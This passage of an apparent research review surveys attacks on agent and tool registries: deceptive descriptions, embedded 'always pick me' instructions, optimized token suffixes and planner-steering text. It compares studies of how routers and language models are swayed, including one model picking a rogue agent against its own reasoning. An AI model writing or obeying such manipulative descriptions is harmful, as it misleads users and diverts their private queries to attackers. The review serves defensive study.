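Adding requests meant for other tools also lowered the figure. On the first catalogue, text of the same length taken mostly from such requests brought it down to 42.2%, while documentation from other tools brought it down only to 64.0%. This fits the example, in which text phrased like a question moves a description towards questions in general. Chakraborty cautions that the borrowed requests and documentation also differed in content, and that the added requests and the test queries came from the same sources, so a shared writing style could explain part of the effect.

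Honest providers can use the same trick. *Re-Invoke* (2024) uses a language model to write likely user questions for each tool and adds them to the tool's text. This improves retrieval, particularly for tools with short documentation. But catching up may be harder than the example suggests. Chakraborty gave every tool one request, using real requests for tools with past use and generated ones for the rest. The tools without past use reached the top five for only 47.2% of their queries.

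### Why the attacker chooses a domain

In the example, the midpoint's score falls as the attacker adds unrelated types of question. Questions within one domain are related, however. If every pair of question types has a cosine similarity of r, the midpoint scores

√( (1 + (n − 1) · r) / n )

As n grows, the midpoint's score falls towards √r instead of zero. With r = 0.5, it scores 0.82 on three types of question and still 0.71 on a hundred. Specialists that score 0.6 would lose all hundred types to it. The attack therefore works better on a subject whose questions resemble one another, such as medicine or tax, than on "anything a user might ask".

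Ben-Tov and Sharif's experiments support this, under conditions more favourable to the attacker than He and colleagues assume. They had full access to the embedding models and planted optimised texts in a collection of 8.8 million passages. When they targeted a single known query, a planted text always reached the top ten. When they targeted a concept, such as Harry Potter or mortgages, they tuned the texts on half of the related queries and tested them on the other half. They also targeted search queries on all topics, again testing on queries they had not used for tuning. The table gives the share of test queries for which a planted text reached the top ten.

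| Embedding model | Score | One concept, 1 text | One concept, 10 texts | All topics, 100 texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E5 | Cosine similarity | 42.6% | 70.4% | 9.5% |
| MiniLM | Cosine similarity | 12.4% | 37.9% | 0.9% |
| Contriever | Dot product | 99.9% | 100% | 93.6% |

On E5, one text aimed at a single concept did better than a hundred texts aimed at everything. The same pattern holds on MiniLM at lower rates. Contriever is an exception, for a separate reason.

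Najjar and colleagues optimise each malicious skill for a cluster of related tasks, typically 3 to 13. They argue that a description tuned to one task tends to overfit its exact wording, while a real attacker publishes once and hopes to catch many users. A description tuned to every task is irrelevant to most of them or visibly suspicious. They reason that tasks in a cluster share vocabulary, so one description can plausibly suit them all. In their tests, optimising for clusters worked better than optimising for individual tasks.

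An attacker who wants to divert queries from several domains can target each one separately. *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages* (2023) describes an attack that groups similar queries and creates one text for each group. In an agent registry, this would usually mean registering a separate agent for each domain.

### Where the picture fails

Queries on unrelated topics have embeddings that point partly in the same direction. In *When Global Gating Is Enough*, Pathak and Sharma (2026) compared the average query of each topic with the average of all queries in five embedding models. The mean cosine similarity ranged from 0.47 to 0.96, depending on the model. This overlap makes it easier for one description to capture queries across many topics than the formula for unrelated types predicts, although honest descriptions may point the same way and gain some of the same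 benefit. Ben-Tov and Sharif found that models with a stronger shared direction were generally easier to attack, and they suggest this explains the gap between E5 and MiniLM.

Some routers do not divide scores by vector length. Contriever uses the plain dot product, so a text with a very long vector can score highly on almost any query. In the example with three types of question, doubling the length of the midpoint's vector raises its score from 0.58 to 1.15, so the limit on breadth no longer applies.

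**A narrow target is not always easier.** *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* (2024) tested searches that match captions to images. One crafted image, optimised on 100 random captions, ranked first for more than 21,000 of 25,000 test captions. An image gives an attacker far more freedom than a readable paragraph does, and honest images may also match captions only loosely (a low c in the example). The result is therefore weak evidence about agent cards, but it shows that the advantage of a narrow target depends on the system.

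The example also assumes that the attacker can write a text whose vector is exactly at the midpoint. *SentAttack* gives some reason to think a text can get close, since it treats the embedding of two joined texts as roughly the average of their separate embeddings, weighted by word count. But when Pathak and Sharma turned ideal vectors into actual text, the results had an average cosine similarity of 0.86 to the ideal and were not fluent. If the malicious description in the example were that far from the midpoint, with the rest of its vector perpendicular to both questions, it would score about 0.61 instead of 0.71 and would barely beat the specialists.

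Word matching has no midpoint, so under BM25 a malicious card has to contain the vocabulary of every type of question it targets. Technical detail lowers the specialists' scores only by making their descriptions longer. With common settings of the constants (k = 1.2 and b = 0.75), a word that occurs once in a description of average length gets its full weight. In a description twice as long it gets 0.71 of that weight, and in one three times as long, 0.55. These figures happen to be close to the geometric ones, but they depend on b, which the router's designer chooses. If b is 0, the extra length from covering more topics doesn't lower the malicious card's score.

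The limit on breadth applies when the router turns the whole description into one vector. A router might instead score each listed skill separately and rank the agent by its best match. In Chakraborty's experiment, the index scored each tool by its best-matching entry, so every extra entry gave a tool another chance to match the query. With such a router, an agent could list one skill for each type of question and score well on all of them, because its skills would not be averaged together.

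## How often the attack wins in ranking experiments

He and colleagues tested their attack by adding one malicious agent to a pool of 527 honest ones and counting how often it ranked first. The honest agents were tools that Mo, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected for *LiveMCPBench*, a benchmark of everyday tasks for agents that use MCP tools. The queries were multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), which researchers normally use to test what a language model knows. He and colleagues sampled 100 questions from each of nine domains: mathematics, algebra, physics, computer science, computer security, finance, law, medicine and history. They tried to divert all the questions in each domain to the malicious agent.

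Five rankers scored the 528 descriptions against every question. One was BM25, and the other four used cosine similarity between embeddings from E5, BGE (Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence), Qwen3 Embedding 8B (Alibaba) and BCE (NetEase Youdao). In this experiment, the attack success rate is the share of questions on which the malicious agent ranked first. Random ordering would put it first on 0.19% of questions.

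### First place against 527 tools

For comparison, He and colleagues tried four cruder strategies: exaggerating the agent's abilities, stuffing the description with domain keywords, describing the domain in general terms, and impersonating an honest agent. The table gives the first-place rate for each.

| Strategy | BM25 | E5 | BGE | Qwen3 | BCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill Description Deception | 68.00% | 50.22% | 68.00% | 67.11% | 75.33% |
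| Keyword stuffing | 10.00% | 26.22% | 58.22% | 30.67% | 38.89% |
| Exaggeration | 6.67% | 11.11% | 44.44% | 31.11% | 38.67% |
| Impersonation | 4.22% | 10.22% | 40.00% | 24.44% | 23.78% |
| Generic description | 0.00% | 1.11% | 3.33% | 0.00% | 1.11% |

The full method took first place on between half and three quarters of the questions under every ranker. Results for the cruder strategies varied much more by ranker. Keyword stuffing reached 58.22% under BGE, within ten points of the full method, but only 10.00% under BM25, which is surprising because BM25 scores only shared words. A likely reason is that exam questions seldom contain the words that label their subject. A question about a patient's symptoms need not include "medicine" or "diagnosis", so a list of such terms adds little to the score. The full method tailors its descriptions to sample questions, so it should pick up more of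 the words that real questions contain.

The generic description covered the subject in broad terms but never ranked first on more than 3.33% of the questions. Ordinary tools beat it on the rest, so a broad description was not enough to win reliably in this pool.

All 25 rates in the table are whole multiples of 1/450. With 900 questions, about half the rates should fall between those multiples, so they may come from 50 questions per domain instead of 100. This would make little difference to the pooled figures but would make any single domain's figure noisier. The malicious description is a bigger source of uncertainty, because He and colleagues use the same text for every question in a domain and report one rate per setting, with no repeated runs. If a second run of the rewriting process produced a weaker description, the rate for the whole domain would drop.

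The paper's headline success rate of up to 98% is for algebra questions under BGE, the highest of 45 combinations of domain and ranker. The overall rate under BGE was 68%, so the other eight domains must average about 64%. Algebra may suit the attack because its exam questions reuse a small technical vocabulary, which lets one description closely match most of them.

The results for medicine and finance appear only as bars in a chart, without printed values, so the 98% is not evidence about either field. Two of the nine panels in that chart are labelled "Computer Science" and none is labelled "Computer Security", so one of the two is probably mislabelled.

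### The pool had few specialists to beat

The attack aims to take queries from honest specialists, so its success in this test depends on how many specialists the pool contains. Mo and colleagues started from 5,588 server configurations on an MCP marketplace, removed the servers that needed access keys, and vetted the rest by hand. This left 70 servers, whose tools they sorted into eight categories: discovery (such as search engines and news), visualisation, file access, code, entertainment, finance, location and miscellaneous.

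The pool has no category for medicine or law. A medical or legal tool could be listed under discovery or miscellaneous, but Mo and colleagues did not build the pool to serve either subject. The finance tools fetch stock prices and cryptocurrency data, which would not help much with an exam question on finance. Removing servers that need keys probably made the shortage worse, since professional legal and medical databases often require a subscription.

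This weakens the result as evidence of diversion, because the attack can divert queries only from specialists that are in the pool. He and colleagues say the test questions should go to honest agents in the relevant domain, but there may have been no such agents for medicine and law. In their method, the attacker first collects the descriptions of the domain's specialists, but they do not say whose descriptions they collected for a subject like law. The low rates for impersonation may also partly reflect a lack of suitable agents to imitate.

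The experiment also lacks a control, because He and colleagues did not register an honest medical agent and measure how often its accurate description ranked first. If that description also ranked first for two thirds of the medical questions, the experiment would mainly show that a medical card outranks a mind-map generator on medical questions. The failure of the generic description is some evidence against this reading, since being about the right subject was not enough. But a generic card is a poor substitute for a real specialist's card, which would list specific tasks.

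Existing data allowed a harder test. Another benchmark, *MCP-Bench* (2025), has 28 servers with 250 tools, 57 of which belong to two servers for biomedical research and medical calculation. *LiveMCPBench* also includes 95 tasks, such as checking stock prices or planning a route. The people who proposed the tasks completed them with the 527 tools and recorded which tools they needed, so an experimenter could check directly whether a malicious description pushed the right tool out of first place.

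The attacker would probably still win some of those contests. Mo and colleagues had people classify the failures of two Claude models on the tasks, and in half of the failures the retriever had missed a suitable tool. One request was to convert a YouTube video to MP3, and the retriever overlooked a downloader whose documentation said it could "extract audio tracks".

Live registries also contain more broken listings than a vetted collection. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) sampled 400 servers at random from a census of 24,135, and only 195 of them ran. A text ranker cannot distinguish broken listings from working ones, so in practice some of the listings that a malicious agent outranks would not have worked anyway.

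### Exam questions and missing answers

MMLU questions usually give the relevant facts in technical language and have one correct answer. A patient asking an assistant is more likely to write that their ankles have swollen since they started some new tablets, and ask whether to worry. It's hard to say which way this difference biases the result. Technical wording gives the ranker more to match against a medical description, which helps the attacker, but a patient's vague message might match every honest description badly and be easier to divert.

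MMLU has also been public since 2020, so a language model that invents medical questions for the attacker may produce some that are close to the test questions. That would give the malicious description an advantage it wouldn't have with real users. A smaller problem is that He and colleagues don't say which of MMLU's 57 subjects they used for finance. None has that name, though the subjects include professional accounting and several in economics. Current assistants can also answer most exam questions without help, so a router would have little reason to delegate them to another agent.

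The experiment by He and colleagues measured only rankings. They called no agent, judged no answers and tried no defence, although they recommend several, including checks on whether agents have the skills they declare. A router that automatically delegates to the top-ranked agent would call the malicious agent whenever it ranked first. If a language model picks from a shortlist instead, how often the malicious agent reaches the top three or five is more relevant. They report that these rates were generally higher than the first-place rate, but show them only in a bar chart.

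### A test against real competitors

Saha, Faghih and Feizi (2026), in *Under the Hood of SKILL.md*, tested ranking against competitors that did serve the same users. They used ClawHub, the registry for the OpenClaw agent. Its skills are instruction packages like those in Najjar and colleagues' study, and each package has a SKILL.md file that describes it and explains how to use it. Saha and colleagues took the top 20 skills in each of five categories: email, travel, tax, health and prompt.

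The researchers altered a copy of each skill only by adding 20 tokens to the end of its SKILL.md file, about 1% of the average file's length. They found these tokens with a search that repeatedly extended the text and kept the versions that made the whole file more similar to a query such as "email" or "tax". The search needed the embedding model's scores but not its weights. The published examples of added text are strings of loosely related words that make no claim about what the skill can do. The experiment therefore shows how much the relevance score can be manipulated without deceptive claims.

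Saha and colleagues report that altered skills had an 86.14% pairwise win rate and ranked in the top ten 80% of the time, both with one OpenAI model, text-embedding-3-small. Both figures sound stronger than they are. A pairwise win means that the altered skill outscored its own original, which doesn't show whether it outranked its rivals. The top ten is out of roughly 20 skills from the same category, so an average unaltered skill would reach it about half the time. The top-three rate is better evidence, at 56% when chance would give about 15%. The altered skills also climbed 6.69 places on average.

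They ran the same search on two sizes of BGE, and then tested text tuned on one model against the others:

| Model used to tune the text | Model used to rank | Outscored its original | Average score gain | Top 3 | Top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI | 86.14% | 16.40% | 56.00% | 80.00% |
| BGE base | BGE base | 53.47% | 1.22% | 19.80% | 58.42% |
| BGE small | BGE small | 44.55% | 1.03% | 14.85% | 52.48% |
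| BGE base | OpenAI | 80.20% | 1.28% | 13.86% | 50.50% |
| BGE small | OpenAI | 79.21% | 1.33% | 17.82% | 49.50% |
| OpenAI | BGE base | 22.77% | 0.07% | 8.91% | 43.56% |
| OpenAI | BGE small | 23.76% | 0.11% | 9.90% | 47.52% |

The search barely worked on the two BGE models. Access to the models' weights helped a little, raising the pairwise win rates to 63.81% and 56.19%. Under BGE, skills with text tuned on the OpenAI model usually scored lower than the originals.

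Saha and colleagues say that text tuned on BGE transfers strongly to the OpenAI model, because it beat the original about 80% of the time. The rest of the table doesn't support that. The average score gain was just over 1%, and the altered skills reached the top three and top ten about as often as chance would predict. Even badly matched text gave a small lift on the OpenAI model, so almost any extra words might. Random text of the same length would have been a useful comparison. Text tuned with access to BGE's weights transferred somewhat better, with about 60% of skills in the top ten and around a quarter in the top three.

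### Adding downloads to the score

ClawHub does not rank by text alone, so Saha and colleagues also tested the altered skills with a score modelled on the registry's own:

S(s, q) = S_lex(s, q) + S_vec(s, q) + 0.08 · log(1 + downloads)

S_lex measures word matches between the skill s and the query q, and S_vec measures how similar their embeddings are. The last term raises the score of popular skills. With natural logarithms, ten downloads add 0.19 to the score and 579 add 0.51. A cosine similarity cannot exceed 1, so a modest number of downloads can outweigh a sizeable difference in how well the text matches.

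The altered skills beat the baseline in 74.14% of cases when Saha and colleagues gave them 579 downloads, the average in a sample of 3,000 ClawHub skills. The researchers then simulated a newly published skill with no downloads, using the 50 newest skills on the registry. The altered versions won 94% of the time at launch and 40% an hour later, presumably because the honest skills had picked up downloads by then. Download counts would give less protection in a new registry, or a new category in an old one, where honest skills have few downloads. An A2A agent card has no field for downloads, so a router gets download counts only if the registry collects them.

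### The same model, very different results

Both studies tested BGE models. Under BGE, He and colleagues' malicious agent ranked first on 68% of questions, while Saha and colleagues' edits did little better than chance. One explanation is that He and colleagues rewrote an entire description, whereas Saha and colleagues added a few words to a long file. Another is that the ClawHub skills competed with 20 popular skills in their own category, while the malicious agent competed with a pool of general tools. The queries also differed, with single words in one study and full exam questions in the other.

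Together, the two studies show only that a provider can move up a text-based ranking by changing just its own text, without seeing inside the model. This holds for word matching and several embedding models. The effect can be large, but it varies a great deal with the model. Text tuned for one model may be useless or harmful on another, which matters for an attacker who can't observe the real router's scores. Neither study measured how often a false description beats an honest specialist on questions from real users. He and colleagues' rates of 50% to 75% probably overestimate this, because real specialists would offer more competition.

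The ClawHub data could help explain the gap between the studies. An experimenter could write a complete deceptive description for the tax or health category and rank it against the 20 real skills in that category, using full user requests as the queries. If the deceptive description still ranked first about 68% of the time under BGE, the gap would be mostly due to the amount of text the attacker controls. If the rate fell sharply, the lack of specialists in the first experiment would be the better explanation.

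## What happens when a language model makes the final choice

A language model that picks from the router's shortlist can interpret the agents' descriptions, so it should easily reject a mind-map generator that ranked first for a medical question. It is much less clear whether the model can distinguish an honest medical specialist from an agent that falsely claims to be one, because it has only the descriptions the two providers wrote.

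Text on a card can sway the model by instructing it to choose the agent, by claiming that the agent is better than its rivals, or by matching the model's preferences in some other way, such as including a usage example. The difference matters for defence because a model that ignores every instruction in a description can still be swayed by a false claim.

### A rogue agent wins a currency query

The best-known demonstration is in LevelBlue's *Agent In the Middle*, from SpiderLabs, a security company's research team. A consultant set up four dummy agents with simple A2A cards. One repeated text, one reported the weather, and one converted currencies. The fourth was a rogue agent whose card described it as good at everything and included an instruction to always pick it. When the consultant asked what one pound was worth in dollars, the model chose the rogue agent.

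In its written reasoning, the model identified the currency converter as the agent built for the job, but it chose the rogue anyway, citing that agent's general superiority and priority.

The demonstration used one query to one unnamed model. A router that picked at random among four agents would choose the rogue a quarter of the time. The consultant didn't report a run without the instruction, so we can't separate the effect of the instruction from that of the boast. With only four cards, there was no ranking stage. In a large registry, a card that claims to do everything would probably miss the shortlist, because the generic descriptions that He and colleagues tested almost never ranked first. The demonstration shows that a model can be misled by such a card, but it doesn't measure how often this happens.

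### Instructions, claims and examples compared

Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran a controlled version of this test with tools in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*. They took 258 user requests from a function-calling benchmark, each with one tool that could handle it. For each request, they added a second tool that was identical except for an edited description, then counted how often the model called each tool with correct arguments. A model could call both tools, so the two rates can add up to more than 100%.

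| Text added to the description | GPT-4.1: edited | GPT-4.1: original | Qwen2.5-7B: edited | Qwen2.5-7B: original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to use the tool whenever possible | 71.5% | 23.6% | 49.8% | 25.4% |
| Claim to be the most effective tool | 79.5% | 18.0% | 58.1% | 18.2% |
| Instruction and claim together | 78.3% | 10.5% | 66.9% | 8.5% |
| Claim of active maintenance | 79.7% | 18.6% | 47.7% | 27.1% |
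| Claim that a well-known AI company trusts it | 55.2% | 42.2% | 39.0% | 36.8% |
| Usage example | 47.3% | 41.9% | 46.7% | 29.3% |
| Longer description | 49.4% | 37.4% | 38.2% | 38.0% |
| All of these and a claimed number of users | 75.6% | 6.2% | 69.6% | 6.2% |

The claim of superiority worked better than the instruction on both models, so teaching a router to ignore commands would leave much of the problem unsolved. The effect of softer signals varied by model. GPT-4.1 strongly favoured a tool that claimed active maintenance, while Qwen2.5-7B favoured it less and barely responded to a famous name.

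A tool's position in the list affected the model's choice as much as any wording did. When the two descriptions were identical, GPT-4.1 called the first tool in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%, and Qwen2.5-7B never called the second. Faghih and colleagues balanced out this effect by running every pair in both orders.

Honest providers can use some of these techniques too. Across ten models, a tool with a usage example beat the same tool without one, 53.2% to 31.5%. The A2A card already has a field for examples, so an honest specialist who leaves it empty may be losing queries needlessly.

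### Rewriting a description until the model picks it

An attacker who can see which tool the model picks can keep rewriting a description and use the version picked most often. *ToolTweak* (Sneh, Yan and colleagues, 2025) automated this. The researchers chose ten tasks, such as weather forecasting and email validation, with five real tools for each, so an unaltered tool should be picked about 20% of the time. For each tool, a language model proposed a new name and description, received data on how often the router's model chose it over 100 queries, and revised them, repeating this for ten rounds. For comparison, the researchers also added the same sales text to each description, combining a superiority claim, an instruction, and claims about trust and maintenance.

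| Model choosing the tool | Unaltered | Rewritten by ToolTweak | Fixed sales text |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat | 20.2% | 81.6% | 68.7% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 19.0% | 73.6% | 76.4% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 19.9% | 50.7% | 89.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 18.9% | 48.7% | 56.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 19.9% | 45.9% | 61.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.8% | 34.0% | 38.1% |

The paper's headline increase, from about 20% to as high as 81%, was on DeepSeek. Gains on the other models ranged from modest to large. The fixed text beat ten rounds of rewriting on five of the six models, even though the rewriting figures are somewhat overstated because they come from the best of the ten rounds. A capable attacker therefore doesn't need much optimisation against these models. An attacker without access to the queries or the competing tools still reached a selection rate of about 60%, compared with about 80% for one with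 full information.

How often the altered tool was picked depended more on which model made the choice than on which model wrote the description. DeepSeek picked the altered tool about 60% of the time whichever model had written its description, while Gemini and Llama mostly picked it 20% to 40% of the time.

*Attractive Metadata Attack* (Mo, Hu et al., NeurIPS 2025) used a similar loop but ruled out embedded instructions. Its rewriting model could change a tool's name, description and list of parameters. The paper tested the rewritten tools in ten simulated workplaces, including IT operations and portfolio management. The attacker knew the agent's domain and tools in the targeted version, but neither in the untargeted version. The table gives the share of cases in which the agent called the malicious tool.

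| Model | Embedded instruction only | Rewritten, targeted | Rewritten, untargeted | Rewritten with instruction, untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 85.40% | 95.58% | 83.10% | 99.20% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.80% | 94.80% | 76.55% | 99.55% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 92.20% | 94.54% | 38.95% | 98.70% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 89.00% | 81.43% | 23.10% | 97.20% |

The 81% to 95% range in the abstract of *Attractive Metadata Attack* covers only targeted attacks, which are the relevant ones here because an attacker who wants medical queries knows the domain. Untargeted attacks did worse on two of the models, which suggests that rewritten text works partly by fitting the task, much as it does in the ranking stage. The fit hardly mattered once the researchers added an instruction.

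A successful attack in this study does not always divert work from an honest provider, because an agent can call several tools in one workflow. Under targeted attack, the agents still completed between 86% and almost 100% of their tasks, and some may have called the malicious tool as well as an honest one. In those cases, the attacker would get the data in the call, but the honest provider would not lose the work.

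### Getting through both stages

Most of these tests hand the model a short list that already includes the attacker's tool, whereas the ranking experiments stop before any model chooses. A real diversion needs both steps:

P(diverted) = P(shortlisted) × P(chosen once shortlisted)

If a malicious agent reaches the shortlist for 80% of queries and the model picks it in 60% of those cases, it captures 48% of all queries. Multiplying rates from separate studies this way would be misleading, because a description that ranks well may not be one that a model tends to pick.

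*Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents*, which appeared at the NDSS security conference in 2026, describes ToolHijacker, an attack that splits a malicious tool's description into two parts. One part resembles the requests users are likely to make, which gets the tool shortlisted, and the other sways the model's choice. On the MetaTool benchmark, the malicious tool always reached the shortlist. GPT-4o then chose it in 96.43% of cases, although the researchers had tuned the text on a stand-in system with a Llama model.

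This is the strongest evidence that a ranking stage and a language model are not two separate barriers. But ToolHijacker is a prompt injection attack, so the second part of its description is written to steer the model and need not describe the tool. The result doesn't show how well a plausible false claim about skills would work against both stages, and He and colleagues didn't test one against a model either.

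### Subtle advertising and crowded markets

In *MPMA*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) compared blunt claims with subtler advertising, because a registry's reviewers might notice the blunt ones. They put one altered MCP server among five competitors with the same function, so random selection would give it 16.67% of the queries. They tested eight kinds of server and five models, with ten queries per server. When the altered server's description began with a blunt claim, the models chose that server for every query in almost all settings.

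For the subtler versions, GPT-4o rewrote the descriptions in four advertising styles, such as emotional language or the appearance of an expert recommendation. The average selection rate depended heavily on the model:

- Gemini 2.5 Flash: 91.88%
- DeepSeek-V3: 78.75%
- Qwen3-235B: 73.75%
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 62.81%
- GPT-4o: 22.19%

Imitating an expert recommendation worked best overall, winning at least 95% of queries on every model except GPT-4o. Results varied widely around these averages. With only ten queries per server, many results were 0% or 100%, and on the same model, emotional text won every query for one server and none for another. Wang, Li and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o may have specific defences, but that doesn't fit well with the fact that a blunt claim in the description still won almost every time on GPT-4o.

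Another test offered the models eight servers that tell the time, six with manipulative names or descriptions and two with plain ones. DeepSeek, Claude and Gemini chose a plain server every time, and their outputs cited a preference for the most straightforward tool. GPT-4o and Qwen3 still chose a manipulative one. The test covered only one type of server, but it suggests that exaggeration works less well on some models when most servers exaggerate.

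After trying to raise the rankings of ClawHub skills, which are packages of instructions, Saha and colleagues tested how agents choose between skills and saw a similar bias. They added one sentence to a skill's description and let an agent choose between the altered copy and the original. The added sentence was a boast, an instruction, a claim of recent maintenance or a claim about security. Each model made 2,000 choices, covering 100 skills, four kinds of sentence and five requests per skill. Averaged over four models, agents chose the altered copy 77.6% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Boasts and instructions had the largest effect.

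That figure may overstate the effect of the sentence. In the paper's examples, the altered skill also has "-pro" added to its name, and Sneh and colleagues found that a small name change can drastically shift a model's choice. One published test case also lists the altered skill first. If the other cases did too, position would account for some of the preference.

### Why identical tools give lopsided results

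Most of these experiments compare tools that work equally well. That isolates the effect of wording, but it also means the model can't pick a worse tool, so the user loses nothing when it chooses the one with the better-written description.

A selection rate of 100% doesn't show that a model puts great trust in the descriptions it reads, because even weak evidence can justify making the same choice every time. Suppose half of all tools are good, and that 60% of good tools and 50% of bad ones claim to be the best. The probability that a tool is good is then 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.5), or about 0.55, if it makes the claim, and 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.5), or about 0.44, if it doesn't. To maximize its chance of picking a good tool, a model should choose the one with the claim every time.

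If 70% of bad tools make the claim, the probabilities become 0.46 with the claim and 0.57 without it, so the model should always choose the plain tool. The right choice depends on how often bad tools make the claim, which the model can't learn from one shortlist. Three of the five models in the crowded market behaved as if they had inferred that the plain tool was better, but the reason they gave was a preference for simplicity.

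Few studies test whether a model chooses the honest specialist when the agents really differ. In Wang's *Advertising to Agents*, praise led one of the two small models to choose a tool that was too limited for the request, but neither model chose a tool for the wrong region or language. The models could catch those mismatches because the descriptions disclosed them. A deceptive medical agent would list the same skills as the specialist, so the model would see two similar descriptions, plus any sales language the attacker added.

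### What carries over from tools to agents

The basic mechanism should carry over from tools to agents, because the model receives both as a name and some text. In *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (2026), for example, the experimenters gave GPT-4o and Gemini Pro a flight-booking request and a list of A2A cards and asked which card to use, which is the same kind of choice as picking a tool.

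Agents are probably easier to promote falsely than tools, because a tool definition includes a list of parameters that the model has to fill in, while an A2A agent accepts ordinary messages. Sneh and colleagues found that models consistently struggled on some tasks where the tools had large, complicated parameter lists, and their attack gained less on those tasks. A2A agents mostly avoid this obstacle, and they also mostly lack a parameter list that might contradict the prose description.

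A wrong choice also does more harm when the candidates' answers differ more. Five weather services give roughly the same forecast, but a good medical agent and a bad one can give very different answers. That difference may also give an honest specialist more specific details to put on its card, but none of the tool studies measured whether such details outweigh a rival's exaggerated claims.

Tool tests also tend to measure a single choice. Sneh and colleagues, for example, counted only the model's first call. An assistant that gets a poor answer from one agent can ask another or stop using the first. If it keeps a record of past results, the selection rates in these studies would apply mainly to its first contact with an agent.

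### When the model plans the whole job

Yu and colleagues studied planners that assign subtasks to several workers instead of picking one agent. They tested eight ways of steering the plan by altering the description of one of the system's seven workers, a database worker that still functioned normally. The table gives the share of GAIA tasks that the system solved in each case.

| Strategy | Intended effect on the plan | Tasks solved |
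|---|---|---|
| No attack | None | 84.31% |
| Agent exclusion | Avoid a suitable worker | 37.25% |
| Dependency disruption | Add redundant checks | 56.86% |
| Overworking | Demand needless extra work | 66.67% |
| Over-fragmentation | Split the task too finely | 68.63% |
| Over-assignment | Give one worker too many subtasks | 72.55% |
| Under-decomposition | Merge steps that should be separate | 72.55% |
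| Intermediate output suppression | Omit results that later steps need | 72.55% |
| Planner prior misguidance | Commit to assumptions too early | 74.51% |

The worst case, 37.25%, came from agent exclusion. The added text made the planner avoid the web-search worker, whose share of plans fell from 60.38% to 3.77%. Many GAIA tasks need information from the web, and without that worker the system largely skipped the research. It processed 87% less text and finished faster, but got fewer answers right.

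Over-assignment had a much smaller effect than agent exclusion. The planner used the command-line worker in 13.21% of plans instead of 1.89%, and more than half of the subtasks that worker received were unsuitable for it. The success rate fell to 72.55%. All the success rates in the table are multiples of 1/51, so they appear to come from 51 tasks. On that basis, six fewer tasks succeeded under over-assignment, which could be partly chance, and 24 fewer succeeded under agent exclusion.

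Neither strategy quite matches what a provider who wants more queries would do. The database worker's description promoted the command-line worker in one case and disparaged the web-search worker in the other. In the one example plan that Yu and colleagues describe for agent exclusion, the honest specialist's work went to a general reasoning worker, so the attacker's own worker gained nothing. An attacker could presumably promote itself or disparage its closest rival in the same way, but Yu and colleagues didn't measure that.

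The attack also requires the planner to read the altered description. This happens automatically in a system that shows the planner all seven workers. In a large registry, a database agent's card would rarely make the shortlist for a web-search task, so this kind of sabotage could affect only the queries for which the card ranks well. DescGuard, the filter that Yu and colleagues propose, removes remarks about other workers from descriptions before the planner sees them.

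### Do stronger models resist better?

The evidence so far doesn't show that larger and newer models are less susceptible, though they should be if susceptibility came from poor understanding. Among the ten models that Faghih and colleagues tested, the most sensitive to the combined claim and instruction was o4-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI. On average, it used tools with this text about 17 times as often as their competitors, compared with about 3 times for GPT-4.1. Faghih and colleagues suggest that reasoning may amplify such preferences. But when they combined every edit in one description, o4-mini chose it only 45.4% of the time, against 37.8% for the original, so it too seems to respond badly to too many edits.

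The models Saha and colleagues tested included GPT-5 and Gemma 4 31B, and both chose the altered skill more often than chance. They report that larger models were generally affected more, with Gemma 4 and Qwen3-235B choosing the altered skill over 80% of the time. In ToolTweak, the two least affected models were among the smallest, although a small model may be less affected only because it makes less use of the descriptions.

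The planner attacks had effects in the same direction on all six models that Yu and colleagues tested, including GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5. Agent exclusion cut use of the web-search worker to zero or nearly zero on each. Over-fragmentation increased needless subtasks most on GPT-5 and least on Kimi K2.5. Agent exclusion also worked on OWL, a different multi-agent system, where it lowered the success rate from 68.63% to 46.00%.

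*Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) covers newer models, including GPT-5.6, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2. It examines how the identity displayed beside each candidate affects which agents a coordinating model uses, so it is more relevant to brand names than to false claims about skills. The newest models in the wording experiments are from the generation of GPT-5 and Gemma 4, and it is unknown how the strongest current models would do on the same tests. Reading descriptions more carefully would not be enough for a model to catch every false one, because a false description can be clear and consistent.

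## Harm to the people whose queries are diverted

A user may be unharmed even if the router sends a query to the wrong agent. The malicious agent might answer correctly to build a good record, or the assistant might discard a bad answer. The survey *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (2026) treats agent selection and the agent's later conduct as separate security problems. The success rates in the ranking and selection experiments measure only selection.

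For a bad answer to hurt someone, several things must happen after the router picks the malicious agent:

1. The assistant sends the agent the query.
2. The agent returns a worse answer than the honest specialist would have given.
3. The assistant passes the answer on or acts on it.
4. The user relies on it.
5. The damage occurs before anyone corrects the mistake.

The number of people who act on unsafe advice depends heavily on what happens after their queries are diverted. In a hypothetical example, the attacker captures 480 of 1,000 medical queries. The malicious agent gives unsafe answers to 30% of them, while the honest specialist would have done so for 5%. If the assistant passes on 70% of unsafe answers and users act on 60% of those, the diversion leads about 50 extra people to act on unsafe advice (480 × 0.25 × 0.7 × 0.6). But the attacker sees the questions of all 480 users.

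The calculation should include the honest specialist's 5% because even a correctly routed query can get an unsafe answer. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), physicians assessed 888 answers from four public chatbots and rated between 5% and 13% unsafe, depending on the chatbot. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised study with 1,298 people in the UK and concluded that participants were better off diagnosing themselves using online searches or their own judgment than using chatbots. Losing honest AI help does less harm if that help is of little use. However, both studies tested general chatbots, and a specialist agent with a good drug database might do better.

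### Two scenarios and no recorded cases

The table traces two hypothetical queries. The first is the ibuprofen question, which the assistant sends with the user's age, dose and other medicines. In the second, a user asks whether to move their retirement savings into another fund, and the assistant attaches the account balance.

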